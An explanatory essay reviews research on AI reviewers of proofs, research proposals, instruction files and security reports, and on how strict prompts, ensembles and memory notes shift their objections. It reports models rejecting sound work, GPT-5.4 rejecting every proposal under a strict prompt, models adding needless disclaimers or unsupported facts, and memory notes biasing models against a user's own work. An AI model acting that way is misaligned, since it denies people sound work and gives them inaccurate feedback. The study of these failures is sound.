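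The larger problem is that the score of 137 out of 140 counts an error as found if any one of the twelve prompts finds it. If one objection were enough to reject a proof, the false objections of all twelve would add up too. If each prompt wrongly rejected 15% of sound proofs, independently of the others, only 14% of sound proofs would pass all twelve. Their errors surely overlap, so the figure would be higher, but an objection from only one of the twelve prompts is a poor reason to reject a proof.

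Across all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, single prompts had false-positive rates as high as 37.3%. The stricter prompts, such as Extreme Skeptic, missed few flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones, while False Lemma Verifier missed many flawed proofs but rejected few sound ones. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 37.3% and a recall of 90% would have a precision of about 85% on the set used for the search, where 70% of the proofs were flawed, but only 21% on a set where 10% were flawed.

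### Combining the prompts into one verdict

Since the error-hunting prompts were too strict to use alone, the researchers ran a second search. This time Claude Code revised the prompts to raise balanced accuracy, so false objections counted against a prompt as well as missed errors. It also looked for the best rule for combining the verdicts. After 30 rounds on the 200 proofs, the researchers tested the best candidates on 400 other proofs and kept the top scorer.

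The final ensemble makes twelve calls to the model. Five use the same general grading prompt. The other seven use different prompts, which ask the model to check the proof step by step, grade skeptically, compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asks, classify each claim, check the conditions of each theorem, or, in two cases, apply standards for particular areas of mathematics. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

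The second search kept a skeptic but gave it very different instructions. Extreme Skeptic told the model to presume that the proof was wrong and reject it over any doubt, "however obvious" the claim seemed. The new prompt still tells the model to try hard to find a reason for rejection, but to report "only real flaws, not nitpicks" and accept whatever a reasonable mathematician would accept. It allows rejection only for a specific flaw that cannot be fixed. The default verdict thus changed from rejection to acceptance, as one would expect if the presumption of error had mainly been adding objections, although the researchers did not test the two prompts against each other.

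The skeptic also has little influence on the vote. Five objections are enough to reject a proof, so the five general calls can reject one on their own, but a skeptical objection has no effect unless four other calls also object. The step-by-step prompt changed in a similar way and now tells the model to ignore minor notational issues and report only genuine mathematical errors.

The ensemble gave the open models higher balanced accuracy on all three collections than the best of the original three prompts for each model. Qwen3.5-35B gained the most, rising from 75.5% to 85.2% on ProofBench. The paper reports the largest gain as 9.1 points, but these two figures differ by 9.7. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones, which gives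 a d′ of about 2.2 and a threshold (c) of 0. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed 5% of flawed proofs but rejected more sound ones.

The ensemble lowered both the false-positive rate and the miss rate, which changing the threshold alone cannot do. Some of the gain on IMO-GradingBench may come from overfitting, because the 200 proofs used in the search belong to that collection. But the ensemble also improved results on ProofArena and ProofBench, and with models other than the one Claude Code tuned the prompts for, which suggests that most of the gain does not come from overfitting.

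### Different searches against more suspicion

For a fair comparison with the ensemble's twelve calls, the researchers ran the best single prompt twelve times and, after seeing the results, chose the voting threshold that worked best for it. The ensemble of varied prompts still had higher balanced accuracy and gave more consistent verdicts on both Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Signal detection theory accounts for this. Suppose that a reviewer examines a proof n times, that each examination has the same sensitivity d′, and that the reviewer averages the evidence. If the errors of any two examinations have a correlation ρ, then the sensitivity of the average is

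$$d'_n = d'\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

Twelve examinations with a d′ of 1.5 each give a combined d′ of 1.66 if the correlation between them is 0.8, and 2.24 if it is 0.4. A model that reads the same proof twelve times under the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes, such as accepting an invalid inequality. An instruction to try each lemma on small cases makes the model check the proof differently, so the mistake may not recur. Asking the model to be harsher changes neither the number of examinations nor the correlation between them. It can only help by making the model examine something it would otherwise have skipped, and in 32 of the 140 flawed proofs, Extreme Skeptic's demand to challenge every claim did not lead the model to the flawed one.

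The 51% disagreement between Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. One objects often and the other rarely, so they would disagree on many proofs even if they ranked the proofs identically from most to least doubtful. The comparison with twelve repeated calls is better evidence because it used the best voting threshold for the single prompt.

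The variety also has to come from separate calls. When the researchers merged all twelve instructions into one long prompt and called the model once, it did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. A single prompt with a list of flaws did work in the backtest experiment, but that list named exactly the flaws that Ulesov and colleagues had planted in short strategies. Checking every lemma for counterexamples is a long task, and a model that has to do it along with eleven others in one answer probably does most of them superficially.

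The experiments do not isolate the skeptic's contribution, because the researchers did not run the ensemble without it or replace it with a sixth copy of the general prompt.

### Setting strictness after the review

The number of objections needed to reject a proof is also a threshold, and it can be changed without altering the reviewers' instructions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran their reviewer up to eight times on each proof and kept every error any run reported. More runs found more real errors but also added false ones, so precision fell as recall rose.

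The method first rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each module separately and is asked simply whether the argument establishes the conclusion. Strictness is applied only in a later call, the calibrator, which receives all the objections and a description of how strict to be, and separates real errors from typos and harmless ambiguities. Typos might matter to an author about to publish, but not to a system that only has to determine whether a theorem holds.

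On 200 competition proofs, with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, this modular method and a direct request to identify faulty steps both found about 90% of the errors, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It did worse when Barkallah and colleagues removed the calibrator, and also when they skipped the rewriting and had the model grade each original step separately, with or without the rest of the proof in view. So neither checking in small pieces nor filtering the objections accounts for the whole gain.

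Ospanov and colleagues found another way to avoid relying on a single lenient or severe grader. Their system has a model argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument is, making more calls for the promising grades. Compared with a majority vote of sixteen ordinary gradings, this raised agreement with the experts from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which already agreed with the experts more than the others, stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it does not help with new proofs.

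### Checking every step of research proofs

Competition problems have known solutions and draw on a limited body of mathematics. Sun tested reviewers on 21 AI-written proofs of problems from FirstProof, a set drawn from mathematicians' own research. Experts had found eleven of the proofs valid and ten seriously flawed.

Sun's agent tries to write out each step of a proof in full, instead of asking whether the proof contains an error. For every claim, it records which facts come from the proof itself, from outside literature, or from routine background. A step counts as verified only when the agent has a proof or a precise source for every outside fact. To mark a step as flawed, the agent must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, and another model call checks whether this is a real error or a quibble about wording. A step that the agent can neither support nor refute stays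 open. If five further attempts make no progress, the agent rejects the whole proof.

Sun compared this agent with three simpler reviewers, all based on GPT-5.4. The second had to read sentence by sentence and was told to be strict. The third split the proof into sentences and examined them one at a time, without the record of sources. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the reviewer also located a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

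| Reviewer | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request for a verdict | 7.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Single request, told to be strict | 8 | 3.67 | 15.33 |
| One sentence at a time | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Step-level agent | 10 | 3 | 18 |

The strict request caught, on average, a third of a flawed proof more per run than the ordinary one, and it rejected one more valid proof. The numbers are tiny and the two setups also differed in the software around the model, but the direction is familiar. A reviewer that read one sentence at a time, without the pressure to be strict, caught more flaws than either single request and wrongly rejected fewer valid proofs. This is evidence against step-by-step reading being the main cause of the rejections under GIMO.

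Sun concludes that the agent significantly outperforms the other methods and that its constraints are indispensable. The table supports this only in comparison with the two single-request methods. The agent caught one more flawed proof than the sentence-by-sentence reviewer but also rejected one more valid proof, so both graded the same number of proofs correctly. The agent caught all ten flawed proofs, which is compatible with a true recall as low as 69%. It rejected three of the eleven valid proofs, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from 6% to 61%.

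The agent can also locate a flawed step without understanding what is wrong with it. One of the flawed proofs relies on a false rule about how the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, behaves in certain infinite spaces. Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of this proof, and it rejected the proof nine times. When it called the step flawed, however, its reason was that the claim contradicted an earlier statement. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, where a contradiction is the goal, so the same objection would also apply to a valid proof.

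In a side experiment, Sun told Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct. Gemini judged all 21 proofs correctly, accepting the sound ones and rejecting the flawed ones. On its face, this is the best result in any of these studies for a prompt that tells the model to look for flaws. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned about the problems from public discussion, because FirstProof and its solutions are online. He gives no score for Gemini with the neutral question, so we can't tell how much the wording helped. The word "nontrivial" may also matter, because it lets the model look for flaws without treating every omission as a defect.

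Barkallah and colleagues tested diagnosis more strictly on a later batch of FirstProof solutions. They kept 16 proofs on which the expert referees agreed, 13 flawed and three sound, with 24 errors in all. A reviewer got credit only for an objection that matched a referee's description of the error. Both the modular method and the direct one, now running on GPT-5.5, had to check definitions and cited results and look for counterexamples. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%, against 54% and 76% for the direct one. The gap is about three errors, too few for a firm conclusion. Repeated runs of the direct method found almost nothing new, which again suggests that a model given the same instructions overlooks the same errors each time.

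### Objections that are true but do not sink the proof

Sun's agent wrongly rejected three valid proofs, two of them for the same reason. Those two concern kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. In the problem, the table of similarity scores is positive semi-definite, a condition that allows zeros on the diagonal, where each point is compared with itself. The agent objected that the proofs take reciprocals of entries in the table, which is impossible for a zero. Experts in the field had accepted the proofs because the kernels they work with normally have positive diagonal entries, an assumption they leave unstated.

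The objection is right that the stated condition does not rule out the case in which the step fails, but it contradicts the experts if it is taken to mean that the proof is wrong. It counts as a false positive here because the experts' verdict defines which proofs are sound, though it is a different kind of mistake from inventing an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also found some false positives of this kind.

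A useful test of an objection is whether the author could answer it with one sentence that the experts would accept. For the kernel proofs, that sentence would be "assume that the diagonal entries are positive". No such sentence can fix the proof that relies on a false rule about Euler characteristics. But adding an assumption narrows the theorem, and if the author had meant to cover kernels with zeros on the diagonal, the same objection would have exposed a real error. A reviewer that doesn't know what the field takes for granted can't tell these two situations apart.

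The third rejected proof supports this reading. It requires a certain group to be linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. Specialists assume this by convention, but the general definition does not guarantee it, so the agent refused to assume it. When Sun stated the assumption and supplied a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted the proof, after raising and withdrawing two false alarms. One of these came from an online source that wrote a series differently from the author. The sketch may have helped as much as the stated assumption, so the missing convention may not have been the only obstacle.

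The Strict Grader prompt seems likely to produce pedantic objections, because it tells the model to pretend not to know much mathematics. Sun's agent rejected sound proofs because it didn't know what specialists take for granted. The pretense stops the model from filling gaps on the author's behalf, but it also removes the knowledge needed to see that a gap is harmless. The Proof Repair prompt addresses gap-filling more directly by having the model fill the gap and then judge whether the proof needed that change. Asking for repairs can itself invite objections, as it seems to have done in Jin and Chen's code reviews, but there the model gave its verdict first, whereas here it attempts the repair before deciding.

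Part of the harm from a pedantic objection comes from the form of the verdict. Sun's agent can leave a step open, but a proof with a step that stays open is rejected, just like a proof with a demonstrated error. An author agent that received the kernel objection as a missing assumption, rather than a bare rejection, could add a line and move on. Sun proposes asking a human expert when the agent cannot settle whether a convention applies.

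## Reviewing plans and arguments

Sun's agent rejected some sound proofs because they left out assumptions that specialists take for granted. Plans and essays leave out far more than proofs do, and most have nothing as definite as a theorem for judging whether an omission matters.

Formal planning problems are the exception because a program called a validator can check their plans. Each problem lists the allowed actions, the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting position to a goal. For example, a robot arm that stacks blocks may lift a block only if nothing lies on top of it. The validator simulates the plan one action at a time and stops at the first action whose conditions do not hold. If the simulation reaches the goal, any objection that the plan fails is false. A team with a validator needs a reviewer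 mainly to judge whether the formal problem describes the real one.

A research proposal, design document or essay has no validator. Reviewers can always say that it should have covered another control, risk or counterargument, and they are often right that it didn't. An objection to such work is false if it misdescribes the work, or if answering it would not affect whether the plan can achieve its purpose or the conclusion follows. Researchers rarely judge each objection this way. They usually ask experts whether the whole piece is sound and count any rejection of a sound piece as a false positive.

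### Research proposals under a strict prompt

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a neutral prompt with a strict one on 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research. A model extracted each proposal, a hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, from a paper submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. The researchers labeled the proposals using the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the papers. They labeled 641 proposals from papers with high average scores as sound and 458 from papers with low scores as unsound, and discarded the papers in between.

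Both prompts required a step-by-step justification and a verdict of "high" or "low" rigor. The neutral one described the two verdicts evenly. The strict one gave the model the role of "a strict ML area chair applying an aggressive rigor filter" (an area chair oversees a conference's reviewers). It also made "low" the default verdict, listed faults to penalize and included the line "If information is incomplete or ambiguous, prefer low."

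The table shows six of the twelve models and the average of all twelve. Each cell gives the result under the neutral prompt and then under the strict one. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Unsound proposals rejected (%) | Sound proposals rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 2.0 / 39.3 | 0.6 / 23.9 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7 / 76.4 | 1.9 / 39.6 | 1.22 / 0.98 |
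| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 / 89.1 | 3.9 / 64.1 | 1.12 / 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 / 94.4 | 5.2 / 81.2 | 1.30 / 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 / 72.2 | 2.8 / 33.6 | 1.33 / 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 / 100 | 25.4 / 100 | 1.04 / about 0 |
| Average of twelve | 26.0 / 80.1 | 8.2 / 63.8 | |

On average, the strict prompt raised recall by 54 points and the false-positive rate by 56. (Ho and colleagues treat approval as the positive outcome, so the 74.0% "false-positive rate" in their abstract is the share of unsound proposals that the models approved.) Sensitivity (d′) fell by more than 0.1 in nine of the twelve models and did not rise by that much in any. Part of the fall may be an artefact, since measured d′ can drop along with the threshold.

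GPT-5.4 was the best reviewer under the neutral prompt, but under the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals. The strict prompt's line about incomplete information probably explains this. A short summary of a plan is always incomplete, so a model that applies the line literally has to reject every proposal.

The models that gained from the strict prompt had approved nearly everything without it. Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.3% even though its d′ fell, because its threshold for objecting had been so high without the prompt. Across the twelve models, balanced accuracy rose for six, fell for five and did not change for one, and the average fell from 58.9% to 58.2%.

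Whether a lab should accept this trade depends on how many proposals it has. Suppose that half of 1,000 proposals are unsound. At the average rates, a neutral reviewer passes 829 of them, of which 55% are sound, and a strict reviewer passes 281, of which 65% are sound. A lab that generates proposals easily and can run only a few experiments might give up nearly two thirds of its sound proposals for that improvement, but a lab with only a handful of proposals would not.

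The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so some proposals may have scored highly because of results that the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one expert per proposal. The published rates imply that these experts called 50 of the 119 proposals with high conference scores unsound, so people also object to bare plans. When the experts' verdicts defined which proposals were sound, the strict prompt again raised both recall, from 35.2% to 85.0%, and the false-positive rate, from 8.9% to 67.5%.

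GPT-5.4 caught obvious flaws without a strict prompt. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It remained insensitive to subtler flaws, and access to the literature helped little with those. ScholarEval, a system that retrieves related papers before it scores a proposal, passed nearly everything at cut-off scores from 5 to 7. With the cut-off at 8, it rejected 34% of the unsound proposals and 27% of the sound ones in the subset tested.

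### Skeptics and assigned dissenters

A skeptical reviewer objects when the work fails to convince it, so its objections depend at least partly on the work. A devil's advocate is told to disagree whether or not the work is right. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 was nominally a skeptic but behaved like a devil's advocate.

In *RedDebate*, models debate how to answer harmful requests. A devil's advocate challenges their responses and an angel agent supports them. Each model then reconsiders its own response in light of both opinions.

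How much an objection reveals about the work depends on the ratio between the reviewer's recall and its false-positive rate:

$$\text{odds of a defect after an objection} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

A devil's advocate objects to all work, sound or defective, so its objection multiplies the odds that the work is defective by 1, which leaves them unchanged. Based on Ho and colleagues' averages, an objection multiplied the odds that a proposal was unsound by 3.2 under the neutral prompt and by only 1.3 under the strict one. Approval was more informative under the strict prompt, where it cut those odds by 45%, compared with 19% under the neutral prompt.

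A devil's advocate can still raise useful objections. If it names an input on which the code fails, or another explanation that the experiment cannot rule out, someone can check the claim, and the result is evidence. Its vote to reject is not evidence, because it was told to object, so the vote should not count towards a verdict. If a panel of twelve rejects a proof after five objections, replacing one reviewer with a devil's advocate whose vote counts means that only four of the other eleven need to object.

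*RedDebate* also has a Socratic agent that asks the other agents for evidence, examples or clarification. This tests weak points without automatically rejecting the work.

A critic's confidence is a poor guide to which of its objections deserve a check. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates about how to score essays, in which an advocate argues for a score and a critic looks for weaknesses in the advocate's reading. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave its own words, and had another model judge the reasoning. Confidence separated arguments with critical failures from the rest with an AUROC of 0.804 for the advocate but 0.634 for the critic, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The critic always spoke second and no critic had neutral instructions, so the order of speaking could also explain the gap. For mathematics, they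 replaced the critic with a verifier that checks the solution and need not find a flaw, since a wrong verification is itself a failure.

### A remembered request for strict feedback

An adversarial framing can reach a reviewer even when the review prompt is neutral, because many agents keep notes about a user and load them at the start of every session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models write such notes after a user complained about lenient feedback, then gave the models unrelated work to review in a new session.

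Each of the user's ten messages described a setback, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking, and frustration at being reassured instead of corrected. The researchers reminded each model to keep a note about the user but let the model choose the wording. About 92% of the notes from five Claude models contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. The later request was simply, "Please comment briefly on the following argument. I wrote the argument."

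The researchers used 40 arguments with valid reasoning as controls. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6, found all 40 sound. The same judges flagged 37 and 36, respectively, of the first 40 arguments from a set with labelled fallacies, so they would probably have caught most faults in the controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also classified the reviews. A review counted as a false objection only if it asserted a flaw, not if it merely raised doubts.

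Without a note, no model asserted flaws in more than 4% of the sound arguments. With notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8.

One example is a business argument that a company can serve existing and new customers at once because customers' preferences lie on a spectrum. Opus 4.7 reviewed it ten times without a note and never asserted a flaw. When it reviewed the argument with each of ten notes, it asserted a flaw every time. One note came from a student who wanted strict feedback after a bad semester and told the model to flag any leap, vague claim or unstated assumption, at least one of which appears in almost any short argument.

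The difference between the two sets of reviews is smaller than the figures of 0 and 10 suggest. The review without a note already criticized the argument's vague evidence, but called the argument reasonable overall and praised it for rejecting a false choice. With the note, the model made the vague evidence its overall judgment and called the rejection of the false choice a straw man, saying nobody had proposed that choice.

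A note that the user wanted "brutal, honest critique" produced a similar result on a proof. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the note for a user who was trying to sharpen arguments, and later applied it to an olympiad solution that human graders had given full marks. Without the note, the model filled in a missing lower bound and marked the proof correct all ten times. With notes of this kind, it marked the proof down in six cases out of ten. In one of those cases, it called the lower bound the essential half of the argument, although the contradiction depends on the upper bound, which the proof supplies.

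Liang and colleagues tested these notes only on sound or strong work, so the experiment doesn't measure recall. In their other results, Fable 5 without a note missed 18.7% of the arguments with labelled fallacies, so stricter reviewing could have added at most 19 points of recall. The notes raised its false-objection rate by at least 50 points. A lower threshold for objecting could alone produce figures like these, because a reviewer with Fable 5's original ability to tell flawed arguments from sound ones would catch nearly every flawed argument if it objected to 54% of sound ones.

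In a test with poems, the notes seem to have biased Opus 4.7 against the user's work in particular, rather than making it readier to object in general. The models had to choose the better of two poems, one of which the prompt attributed to the user. When the user's poem was the stronger one, Opus 4.7 chose it 55% of the time without a note and 24% with one. A general readiness to object would not explain this drop, because the model had to choose one of the poems either way.

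In GPT-5.6, the notes moved the results in the same direction but only slightly. The researchers scripted the conversations and loaded every note automatically, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But it shows that a developer comparing a neutral prompt with a harsh one should make sure the reviewer's memory is empty.

### Omissions that people inside a project notice

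Models readily object to what a plan leaves out, but they seldom find the omissions that matter to the people who will use it. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell a coding agent which commands to run and which conventions to follow in a software project. Like a project plan, an instruction file has no test suite.

The researchers collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files and checked whether each was well founded. They ran three review tools on 446 of the changes, giving each tool access to the full project. OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised 3.9% of the 1,912 human concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. Together, the three tools raised only 6.9%. A tool's comment matched a human concern only if it made the same point in the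 same direction, so this resembles right-reason detection.

A third of the concerns people raised were about something missing that the agent would need, such as a prerequisite or an example. The best tool found 27 of these 648 concerns. The tools found only one of the 146 complaints that a rule was too trivial to include, and none of the 38 about invented files or practices. Authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed and whose outcome was known, so most were worth raising.

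The study didn't vary the framing, so it cannot show whether harsher instructions would have helped. They might have helped Codex most, since about a third of its reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. The other two tools wrote substantive reviews and still missed over 96% of the concerns. Whether a rule is necessary often depends on the project's history and its maintainers' intentions, and asking a reviewer for more objections doesn't give it that information.

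The study also cannot provide a false-positive rate, because every file in the benchmark had at least one real concern and nobody labelled the tools' other objections as right or wrong. Yang and colleagues do describe a few confident errors. For example, Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding GPU installation, although the author had explicitly decided against both.

Their one example of a fabricated objection is doubtful. Codex and Claude Code both claimed that Java 25 was the latest long-term support release, while the human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. Java 25 became a long-term support release in September 2025, so the tools may have been right when they ran and wrong only as of the file's date.

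### What objections do to a document

An author agent that takes every objection seriously may add a disclaimer for each one, weaken unrelated claims, or invent facts to fill a supposed gap.

Language models can add disclaimers to a text before anyone has objected to it. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that the text would "hold up under peer review". They counted the qualifications that were not supported by the material the model had. In paragraphs that analyze results, the originals contained 0.04 of these per 100 words, and GPT-6 Astra's versions contained 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims, while the other models almost never retracted any.

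The researchers then varied the request. Asking for the text to be polished added no qualifications. Asking GPT-6 Astra for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, added about 80% as many qualifications as asking for text that would survive review. Warning that reviewers are harsh had about the same effect as asking for text that would survive review, or a somewhat stronger one. Asking the writer to address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise had the strongest effect. So for these writers, being asked to look for particular weaknesses mattered more than how severe the expected critic was.

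Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new. AI reviewers gave the text lower scores when only the qualifications were removed, while human readers in a small study found the qualified versions harder to read. An author agent that revises until an AI reviewer is satisfied therefore has a reason to keep the qualifications.

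Actual review comments had a larger effect. When models reviewed a paragraph and then revised it to address their own reviews, GPT-6 Astra retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims in the first round and Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%. The revision prompt ruled out new experiments and results, so the models had few ways to answer an objection except to concede it.

Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, examined how addressing review points affects the rest of a document. GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 short business-project drafts into reports of about 500 words, with a list of review points to address. When each point bundled several issues, 40% of the claims unrelated to the review survived. Splitting the list into single-issue points raised this to 70%, and an instruction not to weaken unrelated claims raised it to 88%.

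Some review points also led the model to invent evidence. When a point asked for a concrete measure or further information, the report sometimes presented an unconfirmed arrangement as settled. Chang stopped this with a rule that responses must not claim more than the available evidence supports.

Chang gave the report-writing agent every concern, with an estimate of how likely a normal reader was to raise it, and told it to disregard the unlikely ones. A concern with a probability of 10% still appeared in the report. Chang therefore uses three agents. One lists possible concerns, a second estimates what percentage of readers would share each one, and a third writes the report after seeing only the concerns that pass a cut-off, normally 50%.

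| Method | Defensive claims added | Unsupported facts added | Draft's claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to expand the draft | 59 | 2 | 80% |
| Instruction to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 | 78% |
| Separate reviewer, filter and writer | 2 | 0 | 93% |

The ban removed most of the defensive claims, but the reports written under it contained 51 unsupported facts, and Chang does not explain why. The filter did better on all three counts. The evidence for the filter is thin, because a single model did the scoring and Chang developed the writing rules on the same 25 drafts. The filter also selects objections that readers are likely to raise, not necessarily correct ones, so a serious flaw that few readers would notice could fall below the cut-off.

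## Reviewers told to refute other reviewers' findings

Chang's filter drops the objections that few readers would share. A harsher kind of filter tries to prove each objection wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one for security flaws, in which a second set of reviewers attacks every flaw that the first set reports. Their instructions are as hostile as any in the earlier cases, but they target the reported flaws instead of the code. When in doubt, these reviewers remove an objection rather than raise one, so the harsher they are, the fewer objections reach the author.

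A developer's blog post, *Ask Your AI to Refute You, Not to Review You* (2026), recommends two stages of skeptical review. When in doubt, the first stage reports a defect and the second rejects the finding. In one run, the first stage raised 29 candidate defects and the second left five, which the developer judged to be real.

The second stage can only remove objections, so it can't raise recall or the false-positive rate. It raises precision if it removes a larger share of the false objections than of the correct ones, but a reviewer that refuted everything would discard every real defect the first stage found. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter also checks only objections already raised, but it does so by running tests. The critic in *Adversarial Review*, which puts a reviewer, a critic and an author agent in one loop, has a similar job.

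### The reports that maintainers have to read

Agarwal was responding to the flood of AI-written security reports reaching the people who maintain open-source software. One of the worst-hit projects was curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers, which had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop on January 31, 2026. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI, worse reports written by people, and reporters who would rather argue for their finding than help fix it.

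The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped accepting submissions on March 27, 2026. Agarwal attributes this to more reports than the people sorting them could handle. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, gave a somewhat different reason, that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Under its earlier rules, the fund paid only for flaws that maintainers had already confirmed, fixed and disclosed, so false reports were probably not the main problem, and filtering them out would not have solved it. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, which had depended on the fund (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

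False reports take up maintainers' time even when they are rejected. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, of which 43 led to a published vulnerability. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the project says it's often harder to establish that something cannot be exploited than to confirm that it can. A refutation stage moves that work from the maintainers to whoever submits the report.

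Refutation does much less about accurate reports. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that by October 2026 made-up reports to curl had practically ceased, and the harder problem was the volume of mostly accurate ones. That month, curl started asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers could share the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg describes the main maintainers as overloaded and says the project needed the change to survive.

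### Four stages of refutation

Agarwal worked alone for 31 days on seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. He developed the method as he went, so the early campaigns used only parts of it.

Before the review, several agents look for candidate flaws. Each gets a different part of the code and different background material, such as a list of past flaws in similar software. Each must also explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages.

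In stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two others are told to "kill" it by showing that it is not. These two see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, because a persuasive argument might anchor them. The candidate survives only if the first agent makes a plausible case and neither of the others refutes it based on the code. Doubt alone is not supposed to count as a refutation.

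Stage B has two advocates and three opponents. One opponent sees a full summary of the case, another sees only the claim, and the third, which uses a stronger model, sees selected parts. Agarwal gives more weight to disagreement from one agent that starts without the earlier discussion than to agreement among several informed agents.

In stage C, agents run the real software to see whether the flaw occurs. Opponents also challenge the claimed severity, which they lowered in eight of nine measured cases. Agarwal states that no candidate reaches disclosure without an empirical test, though a candidate with a strong argument but no test result may go on to stage D with a flag.

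In stage D, a critic from a different model family receives a short summary and reviews the candidate independently. Most of the other agents were Claude models, and Agarwal reasons that reviewers from one family may share mistakes learned in training. When this critic refutes only part of a claim, the candidate returns to an earlier stage.

He ran no version with neutral reviewers and none with a stage removed, so the results can't show what the order to kill contributed.

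### How many candidates survived

About 171 candidate security flaws entered stage A, and about 36 came out of the pipeline. The counts for each stage below follow from the rates Agarwal gives.

| Stage | Candidates entering | Candidates removed |
|---|---|---|
| A: first adversarial reading | about 171 | about 108 (63%) |
| B: second adversarial reading | about 63 | about 27 (42%) |
| C and D: test and outside critic | about 37 | about 1 |

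The last row can't be quite right, because Agarwal credits the outside critic alone with about five kills. He assigned the kills to stages himself after the campaigns ended, and some campaigns added new candidates partway through. The table supports only the rough conclusion that most of the kills happened in the first two stages.

In a cleaner trial on two libraries, lcms2 and wolfSSL, the final version of the method killed 25 of 30 candidates. This 83% kill rate depends on how many of the candidates were false to begin with, so it doesn't measure accuracy. When Agarwal looked for defects in the text of the C++ standard, he confirmed about 20 of 23 candidates, nearly all of them editorial.

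Confirmation by outsiders is better evidence. Four findings received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, though one was still under embargo. Maintainers also merged eight other security-related fixes. If each of these twelve corresponds to one candidate, outsiders had accepted about a third of the 36 surviving candidates when the paper appeared. Other findings were still under review, so the true precision may be much higher. The "36+" outcomes in the paper's abstract are a different count that includes the C++ work, in which the standard's committee accepted one defect report and its editors merged five corrections.

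### Real defects that the reviewers killed

Agarwal acknowledges that the method optimizes precision and doesn't measure recall. Outsiders reject false reports that pass review, but they never see the real flaws that reviewers dismissed, so they can't report those mistakes.

In the one documented case, from the color-management library lcms2, the reviewers unanimously rejected a candidate flaw because the input needed to trigger it seemed too large for a realistic attack. Another agent, assigned to look for a way to make the flaw matter, then found that a far smaller input would trigger it. The flaw became one of the four CVEs. The ordinary stages would have discarded it, and Agarwal describes keeping it as a human override.

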